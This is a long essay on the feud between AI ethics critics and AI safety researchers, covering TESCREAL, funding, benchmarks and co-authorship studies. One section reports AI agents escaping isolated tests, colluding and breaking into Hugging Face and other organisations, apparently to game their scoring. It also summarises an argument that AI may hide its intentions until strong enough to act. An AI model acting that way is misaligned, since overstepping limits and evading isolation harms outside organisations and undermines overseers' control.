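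This argument is good but incomplete. A hospital can test a general model on one job, such as summarising patients' notes, and forbid every other use. But it would learn little from this about what the model does for millions of people without that restriction. Safety researchers similarly complain that they cannot check a powerful system's behaviour in every situation. They look for better tests, whereas Gebru and Torres would prefer not to build the system.

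### Ranking people and concentrating power

Bender also objects to what the goal assumes about people. She traces the idea of a single measurable intelligence to race science, which used it to rank human groups. In her 2026 lecture, she quotes Alexis Baria and Keith Cross, who argue that comparing brains to computers supports a hierarchy in which rational beings matter more than emotional ones. They also argue that people have used this hierarchy to justify ruling over women and other races.

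Some effective altruists did rank people this way. Carla Zoe Cremer, the Oxford researcher who had co-written "Democratising Risk", described an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with an IQ of 100 and added points for IQ only above 120. But comparing machines doesn't require ranking people. A researcher can test whether a program solves more mathematics problems than last year's version without believing that mathematicians deserve more respect than nurses.

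The complaint about power concerns who will own such machines and who will have to obey them. Bender quotes the computer scientist Ali Alkhatib, who calls AI "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals". One of her examples is Albania, whose prime minister announced in 2025 that a chatbot would decide public tenders to prevent corruption. She argues that if those decisions take judgment, officials are avoiding a duty voters gave them. She also cites an estimate that global investment in data centres rose from $26 billion in 2023 to $57 billion in 2024, and few organisations can spend that much.

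Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna brought these arguments to general readers in *The AI Con* (2025). They call AI a con because a fluent chatbot makes unrelated products sold under the same name look more capable than they are. They treat predictions of doom and paradise as two versions of the same sales pitch, and recommend ridicule to resist both. They present AI safety as part of the hype. Yet their warning about power would apply even if the machines worked, because a company whose machine could replace most workers would be more powerful than one whose machine only seemed able to.

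### The seven movements

Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle" in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The acronym began as shorthand. Torres said at the 2023 Truthdig event that they kept having to explain which overlapping movements each person belonged to, and that the lists for people such as Nick Bostrom had become unmanageable.

| Movement | Central belief | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
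| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become more than human | Julian Huxley's 1957 essay |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and life can expand without limit | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform the world | The word dates from 1991 |
| Cosmism (modern) | Our descendants should fill the universe and redesign it | Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
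| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | The website LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should find and fund the ways of doing the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | The word dates from 2017 |

Gebru and Torres begin their history with Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that people could breed a more gifted race and later coined the word "eugenics". Governments took up the idea, and California sterilised people it considered unfit from 1909 to 1979. Huxley, whose essay gave transhumanism its name, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years after writing it. Gebru and Torres call these attempts to control who had children the first wave of eugenics. In the second wave, genetic engineering and other technologies made it seem possible to improve people within one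 generation, and modern transhumanists took up that hope.

The argument then links transhumanism to AGI. Goertzel, a transhumanist and Cosmist, co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and wrote of "transhuman AGI". Gebru said at the Truthdig event that she had expected to find a subtle influence of eugenics and was surprised by how direct the link was. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) lists four features that the paper attributes to the movements: they share ancestors and members, expect either a paradise or an apocalypse, tolerate discriminatory attitudes, and have great influence on the technology industry.

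According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres then say that the race for AGI does damage by producing systems without a defined purpose, using enormous resources, and letting companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they sell unsafe products. They say it also draws money away from other work. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, which translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although large models perform badly in those languages. Gebru and Torres recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

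The evidence is uneven. Huxley's part in both movements is documented, and Goertzel stated his aims openly. The evidence is weaker for effective altruism, which began with global poverty and took up AI later. It is linked to eugenics mostly by people who belonged to several movements and by an interest in intelligence. Gebru and Torres also admit that many people who work on AGI don't hold these beliefs, so they need to show that those who do have enough influence to drive the work of the rest.

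### If the backers disappeared

In the paper, that influence comes from wealthy backers. Jaiswal, summarizing the paper, names Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and others, and says they contributed tens of billions of dollars to the movements. The specific sums Globaia takes from the paper total about $1.5 billion. Two thirds of that is the pledge to OpenAI, most of which the donors never paid, so the tens of billions must include a great deal besides AI.

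Without these donors, Gebru and Torres could not explain why seven small movements came to matter to the world's largest companies, but they could still make their claims about eugenics, discriminatory attitudes and the danger of systems that nobody can test. If a national academy of sciences funded AGI for Goertzel's reasons, they could trace the ideas to the same origins. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page for the paper at Gebru's institute, DAIR, also separates the money from the ideas. It starts with companies "throwing money" at AGI and then turns to the question of what motivates the goal.

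Torres gave a similar account in an interview with the magazine Tribune, *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (Midlane, 2025). The world is full of bizarre and dangerous ideas, Torres said, but people ignore most of them because the ideas have little power. On this view, money is a reason to fight an idea that is already bad. Torres's three reasons for leaving longtermism also concerned its ideas: reading scholars who were not white men, finding the philosophical arguments weaker than expected, and learning how earlier utopian movements had turned violent.

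Gebru's history is the best evidence in the dispute, because she described both her first reaction and what changed. She heard about effective altruism more than ten years before the Truthdig event, and she said its plan to give money away as efficiently as possible "rubbed me the wrong way". She felt it replaced people in one's own community with an abstraction. She thought it was ridiculous when someone later told her that a tiny chance of a murderous superintelligence outweighed everything else because so many future people were at stake.

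She did not campaign against it then. People with such views were on the fringe of AI, and she could avoid them. In her telling, that became impossible once they were "at the forefront of all of the funding", with companies such as Anthropic raising hundreds of millions of dollars. She felt they were preventing her from doing her job, so she wanted to write the paper. If her memory is accurate, she rejected the ideas before the large donations, and the donors' influence later led her to attack those ideas in public. However, she gave this account after the quarrel had become bitter, and people often remember disliking an opponent from the start.

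She also thought the ideas suited the donors. She argued that a billionaire can follow an ideology about saving humanity without giving up his fortune or treating his factory workers better. This is an objection to what funders gain from the ideas, so it wouldn't apply without rich donors. But it also depends on her view of the ideology, since she would hardly have complained if the same men had been funding her own kind of research.

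Public funding did not end such criticism. AlgorithmWatch complains about the Alignment Project in the same passage as grants from OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. It objects that all three funders treat superintelligence as humanity's destiny and put it ahead of questions such as democratic government. The Alignment Project is a British programme backed by government institutes in Britain and Canada, as well as by companies and philanthropists. Because its money is partly private, this is only modest evidence that the complaint would survive under public funding alone.

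### Ancestry, labels and a shortened quotation

Häggström accused Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology" for linking the movements, page after page, to discredited ideas such as eugenics and racism. An idea's origins alone are a poor argument against it, since Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced correlation, which ethics researchers use to expose biased algorithms. Gebru and Torres make a better argument when they cite present-day discriminatory attitudes, because those could affect whom a machine serves, wherever the attitudes came from.

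Häggström's most serious charge is about a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had said that machines much smarter than people were a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, which he said "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström says that Gebru and Torres left out the last fourteen words of Hinton's sentence, and calls the cut malicious.

The missing words show that Hinton did not dismiss present harms. The shortened version still correctly reports that he ranked them below his own concerns, which is what offended Gebru. She had already told the Truthdig audience that Hinton called her concerns minuscule compared with his, a harsher word than he had used on CNN. Both versions make Hinton sound more contemptuous than he was, though neither proves malice, and people who rely on such versions will find reconciliation harder.

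Other replies attack the label. The writer Ozy Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether it explains anything about Silicon Valley. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* calls it a lazy concept that reduces a varied set of ideas to its worst adherents. The label covers people who want opposite things. Moskovitz funds research on the dangers of AI, while the investor Marc Andreessen, whom the TESCREAL paper also counts as a backer, thinks worrying about those dangers holds back progress.

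Torres replies that people in AI safety and people who want to speed up AI both imagine a future of digital people spread through space, and disagree only about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Jacobin (2025) introduces an interview with Torres by saying that many technology leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans. Häggström had thought it absurd to put the two groups on the same side, but after studying Torres's case he conceded that some facts support it. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement and kept racing to build AGI. Torres's argument fails for anyone in AI safety who does not want that future. A parent who fears that AI will kill her children may have no wish to colonise space, and she won't necessarily support building AGI once somebody works out how to make it safe.

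Häggström wants ethics and safety researchers to unite against the accelerationists, but in practice the sides have shifted. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist not connected to Margaret Mitchell's side of the dispute, argued alongside Meta's Yann LeCun that AI poses no existential threat.

### Whether such a machine could exist

Häggström bases his case for the danger on two claims about goals. The first is that a machine of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not make it kind. The second is that most goals give a machine the same reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. He can make both claims without the concept of AGI.

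Häggström's claim that people can build a machine able to overpower them assumes that intelligence is a kind of information processing, which Bender disputes. She lists earlier comparisons for the brain and nerves, including Descartes's hydraulic machinery and a nineteenth-century piano, and argues that the computer is only the latest. If she is right, Häggström has not shown that engineers can reproduce a mind. But a machine would not have to reproduce a mind to be dangerous, since a program that can find a flaw in a bank's software threatens the bank even if it works nothing like a brain.

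Häggström attributes the critics' resistance to politics. He says a threat to everyone doesn't fit their picture of privileged against marginalised groups, so they may accept weak evidence that the threat isn't real. This might be true of some people, but it can't explain why LeCun, who doesn't share those politics, also dismisses the danger, and it doesn't address Bender's argument about brains.

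Torben Swoboda and colleagues took the critics' arguments more seriously in their 2025 study. They reconstructed the Distraction Argument and two others. One is that the real threat comes from people who misuse AI or trust it too much, not from the machine. The other is that people will have many chances to notice a dangerous system and stop it before a catastrophe. These two arguments depend partly on how machines behave and how closely companies watch them, and new evidence on both questions appeared in 2026.

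### Higher scores and faulty tests

The clearest gains came on ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to be hard to prepare for. It puts a system into small game-like worlds without instructions and measures whether it can work out what to do. People can solve all of them. The best AI system scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7%.

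Astra also did well in mathematics, an unrelated field. The best score on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. Because one model made both gains, they are some evidence against the claim that AI consists of separate systems built for separate purposes.

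But there was also good evidence that year for Raji's warnings. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when it ran with different supporting software, so the result depended heavily on that software. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, had to correct errors that affected 42% of the test's problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and found that at least 59.4% of them rejected correct answers, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Success on tests did not guarantee good research either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents investigate two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both results.

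The gains therefore count against the view that language models can only produce plausible text, but do little to settle whether AGI is a coherent goal. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, while the foundation that runs the test said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic from outside AI ethics, disputed that it was, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). No test score could have settled whether Astra was AGI, because the term has no agreed definition.

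### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. Some agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

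The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, Britain's AI Security Institute described simulated tests of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

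These cases fit Häggström's second claim fairly well, because the agents took harmful steps that nobody had assigned in order to do better at their assigned tasks. The cases don't show that any system sought power for its own sake or could have beaten people who were trying to stop it. Still, "ghost story" no longer seems a fair description of the worry that companies may lose control of their systems.

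The Hugging Face attack also tests the argument that people will have chances to intervene. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI concluded on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. People stopped the agents and OpenAI later paused some training, so there was a chance to intervene. But it came a week after the attack, with help from Hugging Face, and a more capable system might do much more in a week.

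### What the critics can still say

| Objection | Does it depend on what machines can do? | Effect of the 2026 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has defined AGI | No | None |
| High scores do not show general ability | Yes | Weaker, though several tests proved faulty |
| Nobody can test an all-purpose system for safety | Partly | Stronger |
| Losing control of AI is a fantasy | Yes | Much weaker |
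| The goal comes from eugenics | No | None |
| The goal concentrates power | No | Stronger if the machines are useful |
| AI safety neglects present harms | No | None |

Before these results appeared, Bender had already argued in her article that a test score is not evidence of an ability such as reasoning until somebody can explain how the system produces its answers. Without that explanation, testers may be attributing reasoning to a system that models which words go together. This is a fair standard for a scientist who wants to know whether a machine understands. It is less useful to Hugging Face, because the programs that broke into its systems may have done so without understanding anything.

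In her February lecture she attributed AI's prominence to investment rather than technical advances. The later results make that harder to maintain, although investment paid for the advances. She also warned humanities scholars not to excuse AI in their own field because it might work in another, since sellers use protein-folding programs to defend chatbots. The results don't affect this warning, because a model that solves mathematics problems may still be a bad way to teach history.

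The TESCREAL paper also applies to the break-ins. Gebru and Torres had argued that describing AI systems as if they were people lets companies escape blame for what they build. A Fortune headline called the July incident a "rogue AI attack", which draws attention to the machine, although OpenAI had trained the agents to attack computers and failed to isolate them. On this reading, the agents are unsafe because nobody had limited what they were for, which is the reason the paper gave. A safety researcher could agree with this account and still call the incident a loss of control.

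An ethics researcher who accepted the evidence of 2026 could therefore drop the claim that the danger is imaginary and still object to the history of AGI, its vagueness and the power it would give to a few companies. She might even object more strongly, since a goal that is both dangerous and undemocratic is worse than a foolish one. But she would have lost her main reason for saying that AI safety has no real subject.

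## How common the hostility is, and technology money against AI safety, 2025 to 2026

Most papers on AI ethics never mention AI safety. The hostile texts of recent years came from a few well-known critics, whose colleagues may not share their hostility. Two pairs of researchers have measured how researchers in the two fields treat each other in academic work. Neither pair measured funding, which changed in 2025 and 2026, when technology investors began to pay for campaigns against AI regulation. That change gave anyone who distrusted AI safety because the technology industry supported it some reason to reconsider.

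### Four ways of treating the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers that were available by July 2025. The ethics half came from the field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES. The safety half came from an earlier collection of safety papers and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because AI safety has no conference of its own.

In the revised version of the March 2026 study, each paper has two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high and scores of 1 and 2 as low, so each paper falls into one of four groups. The revised version leaves out 19 papers because their full text was not online.

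| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 2.0% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.7% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 0.9% |

A paper in the coexistence group covers the other field's topics but not its positions. A bridging paper looks for common ground and admits real disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but low scores show only that a paper doesn't discuss them. For example, an engineer who tests a hospital's software for racial bias has no particular reason to bring up superintelligence.

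Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from AI ethics (1.48% of that field's papers) and six from AI safety (0.34%). This fits Häggström's impression that the attacks come mostly from the ethics side. But even among ethics papers that mention AI safety, only 5.5% are confrontational.

The confrontational and bridging papers discuss similar topics. About 44% of each group deal with how people should think about catastrophe, and about 28% of the confrontational papers and 24% of the bridging papers question the concepts and stories used to describe AI. Objecting to AI safety's ideas therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a researcher hostile, since researchers can share the critics' doubts and still try to work with the field. However, the groups are small, and a language model sorted the themes without an independent check.

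### How far to trust the count

A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, also assigned the engagement and integration scores. To check it, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. These were the 172 that the model had first placed in the three rare modes, plus 100 random papers from the disengaged group. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

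Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. The researchers then read the model's explanations wherever their scores differed from the model's, and changed their own scores if they found the explanations convincing. That raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are not an independent test, since the model's explanations had by then influenced the people checking its scores.

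The check on papers classed as disengaged was also limited. If the model had missed one confrontational paper in every hundred of these, it would have missed about 34, and the true number of confrontational papers would be twice what it found.

Other errors go the opposite way. A paper can score high on engagement and low on integration if it criticises the other field at length and politely but doesn't try to combine the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples include the argument by Raji and her colleagues that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works better than it does. That is a disagreement about facts, and someone can hold this view without thinking AI safety is illegitimate.

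The sample also leaves out books, magazines and social media. Gebru's WIRED essay, Bender's 2023 post, *The AI Con* and the TESCREAL paper all appeared outside the two conferences. Conference reviewers tend to discourage insults, which social media readers may reward. The count is therefore good evidence that open hostility is rare in formal research, but it is weak evidence about the people who made the quarrel famous.

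### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the divide through co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 216 key terms and that a language model classified as mainly about ethics or safety. They then linked people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In the resulting network of 4,564 authors, 83.1% of links connect people in the same field. The share was significantly lower when they shuffled the field labels at random.

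But 51% of these authors had used terms from both fields' lists. One matching term was enough to put someone in this group, and the lists include words as common as "explainability" and "misinformation", so many of the 51% may work almost entirely in one field. Even so, the two fields seem less divided by subject than by co-authorship.

AI safety and AI ethics depend on a few researchers to connect them. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of them. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of co-author ties within one field rose from 83.1% to 90.7%.

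They take this as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile. However, when the researchers were randomly relabeled, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains. Contact between any two random camps of these researchers would have depended almost as much on the same few people, because a few academics write papers with nearly everyone.

Chains of co-authors connect 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so part of the distance between the fields comes from ethics researchers working in small groups that have little contact with one another.

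### Does the divide follow the funding?

Roytburg and Miller blame the divide partly on separate "funding streams", along with separate conferences and university departments. They have no data on grants, so the funding claim is a guess. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more careful, leaving funding out of their study but writing that private funding, lobbying and similar influences "may be the primary drivers of radical confrontation". They also ask whether some sources of money encourage confrontation more than bridging the divide.

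Even a perfect match between donors and fields would not show that funding divided the researchers, because they may have separated first and then applied to different donors. Their training could also explain both the separation and the different donors, since sociologists and engineers rarely write papers together, whoever funds them, and usually apply to different funders.

Timing could help separate these explanations. If money divided the fields, researchers should have collaborated across them until they received grants, and then stopped. The papers Roytburg and Miller studied begin in 2020, five years after Musk's gift to AI safety and three years after the start of the ethics fund, so their network starts too late to show whether the funding or the division came first. A better study would go back to about 2010 and compare each author's grants with their later co-authors.

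Both studies express hope for reconciliation, and a suspicious reader could ask who funded them. Kasirzadeh works at both Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, and part of her funding came from Schmidt Sciences, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded. Gyevnár received British public funding. They have published their data, so a critic who distrusts Google can check their count.

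### Technology money on the other side

A change in who supports and opposes AI safety could be more informative than a correlation. According to TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It supports candidates who favour the AI industry and campaigns against those who want to regulate it. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments.

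Technology money also went to the other side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

The argument intensified sharply in September 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%. The heads of both companies called for more safeguards and slower development, while President Trump called the fears a hoax.

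Some people in technology and finance then attacked the warnings with arguments that AI ethics researchers had used for years. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to armies and police forces, wrote that effective altruism was the ideological force behind AI safety. He used Bankman-Fried as a warning that people can hide self-interest behind the movement's language, Free Press Journal reports. Andrew Ng called the fear of extinction "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable, and suspected a publicity campaign. The investor Steve Eisman thought AI companies were trying to "manufacture a crisis" because regulation would protect them from competitors.

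| Argument | Earlier ethics critic | Opponent in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism and its donors drive AI safety | Gebru, 2022 | Sankar |
| The feared event is fiction | Whittaker, Bender | Ng |
| The fear distracts from real problems | Crawford, 2016 | Ng |
| Warnings help companies get the rules they want | Nature's editors, 2023, in part | Eisman |

AI safety's critics in the technology industry want different things from its critics in AI ethics. Ng thought warnings of extinction drew attention away from engineering problems such as testing and cybersecurity, whereas Crawford worried about discrimination. Sankar, of Palantir, accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, an accusation that an ethics researcher might also make against Palantir.

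Palantir's Sankar made nearly the same complaint about Bankman-Fried that Gebru had made in WIRED, though he can hardly object to technology fortunes as such. The overlap shows that these arguments are poor evidence of why someone makes them. It doesn't make the ethics critics wrong or allies of Palantir.

If ethics critics had opposed AI safety mainly because the technology industry backed it, they might have softened their opposition when much of the industry turned against it. They might at least have welcomed calls for regulation from people Andreessen's committee opposed.

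### What the critics said that autumn

Gebru did not soften her criticism. WIRED quoted her in the headline of an interview as saying that talk of doom was "meant to distract us". Moskovitz (2026), a Mastodon user, not the Facebook co-founder, passed on her reply to reports of models going rogue: "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" Gebru said that when a bridge falls down, people ask who built it so badly.

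The bridge comparison is a good argument against companies that blame their models, but a weaker one against AI safety. Engineers also study how a bridge failed so that the next one will stand, and much AI safety research studies failures in AI systems for the same reason.

On 17 September 2026, Bender, Alex Hanna and Decca Muldowney published *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a reading list for worried people. It described a subculture in the industry that "fervently believes" it is building a machine god, and complained that policymakers were falling for what was really Big Tech's own story. They therefore accepted that many of the people giving the warnings were sincere but still thought the warnings served the companies, which is how Horkheimer had judged scientists.

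Bender put the commercial explanation more bluntly in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026). Asked whether the apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy, she said yes. As in *The AI Con*, she treated predictions of doom and paradise as the same story, which she called fiction meant to persuade customers to buy the technology as soon as possible. Her answer does not depend on who pays for AI safety research.

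Gebru also focused on companies. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that she said Musk, Altman and Amodei were presenting faulty systems as superintelligent. She thought they wanted to regulate themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own purposes.

Her recent example was a set of voluntary safety standards that technology executives had signed at the White House two days before the interview. Other evidence is less favourable to her. Free Press Journal notes that Altman had said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of safety requirements, and a company that wants to escape all regulation would not usually ask for one. He could still have hoped for rules that OpenAI could afford and smaller companies could not, but that is Eisman's charge, which is different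 from the claim that the companies want to be left alone.

Gebru's most direct criticism of donors came in November, in the podcast *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). She named Musk, Thiel and Tallinn as people who had put money into AI while warning that it might end humanity. She suggested that billionaires worry about such things because they are too privileged to imagine anything else attacking them, and called the new warnings "the same old, same old, basically, with more money". She also said that "magical machine gods don't exist", an objection to the idea itself that she would presumably also make to a researcher with no money.

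She also described an exchange with Musk in 2015, the year of his gift to the Future of Life Institute. She asked him why he was so worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could. If she remembers this correctly, she was already challenging the idea when the first large donation arrived, though she was recalling the conversation eleven years later and has criticised Musk many times since.

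One of her claims is hard to test. She said OpenAI and Anthropic had been playing up the danger before selling shares to the public, and were now using it as an excuse not to sell. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* similarly suggests that a slowdown might give some companies time to raise their profits before a sale. If a warning counts as marketing whether the company sells shares or postpones the sale, neither decision can be evidence against her claim. It would be fairer to test whether companies accept burdens that their competitors avoid.

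Late in 2026 Gebru also criticised governments. In a CNN interview described in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she said that talk of future autonomous machines and rivalry between countries draws attention away from discrimination and the power of large companies. She argued that when officials treat AI only as a matter of national security, they can make decisions about it without public debate. This objection doesn't depend on technology donors, because it applies to work that a defence ministry pays for.

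These statements come from only three or four people, so they are not a survey of AI ethics researchers, but these people are among those whose hostility needs explaining. They talked mostly about fiction, marketing and neglected harms, and much less about the philanthropists who fund AI safety. The industry's new campaign against regulation did not bring them closer to AI safety.

### Softer views outside the core group

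Opinion did shift elsewhere on the left, where many people had shared the ethics critics' suspicions. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to The Contrarian, he had visited Yudkowsky's institute earlier in the year. He appeared at the same Washington conference as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who also wanted to slow AI down.

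Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* says the people who reflexively dismissed Coxon's warning as an attempt to scare them were mostly left-leaning critics of AI. It calls this response too easy, but also ridicules AI researchers for putting percentages on the chance of extinction. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but found his account of the companies disturbing and plausible.

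Other critics did not change their views. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who predict extinction are really saying that their work is important enough to need enormous investment. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists accept such predictions from anyone in the industry and treat critics like Bender as token sceptics.

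Futrelle softened in response to reports of what AI systems had done, and none of the people who softened said that AI safety had found better donors. If new evidence about the danger can change a suspicious person's mind while the donors stay much the same, doubt about the danger was probably an important part of the original objection. However, these people are journalists and politicians. Unlike AI ethics researchers, they had not spent years quarrelling with AI safety, and they had less to lose by changing their minds.

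### AI safety's own fortunes

A good reason not to read too much into the critics' reaction is that technology money still funded AI safety even after it began to fund the field's opponents. By 2026, AI safety's richest supporters were also much richer than before.

Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;*, which draws on a Washington Post article, gives the example of Hubinger, whose warning in 2022 attracted hardly any attention when he worked for a little-known non-profit. Four years later he gave a similar warning as a team leader at Anthropic, and his post got tens of millions of views. By then Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

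At that price, 1% of the company is worth $10 billion, about thirty times what Open Philanthropy had granted for work on extreme AI risks by 2023. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Some of that money will go to other causes, but even a small part of it could give AI safety far more money than it had when Gebru first complained about its donors.

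The donors and the companies have also become harder to tell apart, which could give critics who objected to AI safety's funders in 2022 more to object to in 2026. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still funds AI safety research. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders (TPR).

On this reading, the critics stayed hostile because the patronage they disliked had grown, and the super PAC merely gave them another group of rich technologists to oppose. Bender's remark that the prophets of doom and paradise tell the same story also fits, because it lets her reject both groups together. The events of 2026 therefore count against the view that ethics critics simply oppose whatever the technology industry supports, but they don't show how the critics would treat an AI safety field with no technology money.

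### New money for ethics and a shared conference

AI ethics was also getting more money. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and the Omidyar Network, started Humanity AI. They promised $500 million over five years to help people shape AI's effects on democracy, education, work and culture, among other things. That is $100 million a year, more than twice Open Philanthropy's yearly average for AI safety up to 2023, though much of the new money will go to activities other than research.

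Gebru and Bender were as harsh a year after this promise as before. If the fields had been fighting mainly because ethics researchers were short of money, a promise of this size might have reduced the hostility. But it may be too recent to have made much difference, and $100 million a year is still little compared with what Anthropic's founders could give.

Part of the Humanity AI money comes from technology fortunes, including those of eBay's founder and of Mitch Kapor, who had already supported Gebru's institute. Ethics researchers who accept it will, as before, have sponsors from the industry they study.

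A few people have tried to bring the fields together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), led by Stuart Russell, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Roytburg and Miller wrote their study with its members in mind. They want the association to hold joint sessions, expect technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, and have people from both fields review those papers. But they point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

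Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that when fields coexist without real contact, they typically work in parallel and never meet. They propose starting with shared problems instead of shared values. One problem that worries both fields is whether tests of AI systems measure what their makers claim. Another is public oversight of AI companies. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety discuss how to give overseers enough knowledge and authority, but only one of the 21 from AI ethics does. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers also discuss it, so some of the ethics researchers who most firmly reject AI safety are working on the same problem as safety researchers who want to cooperate with them.
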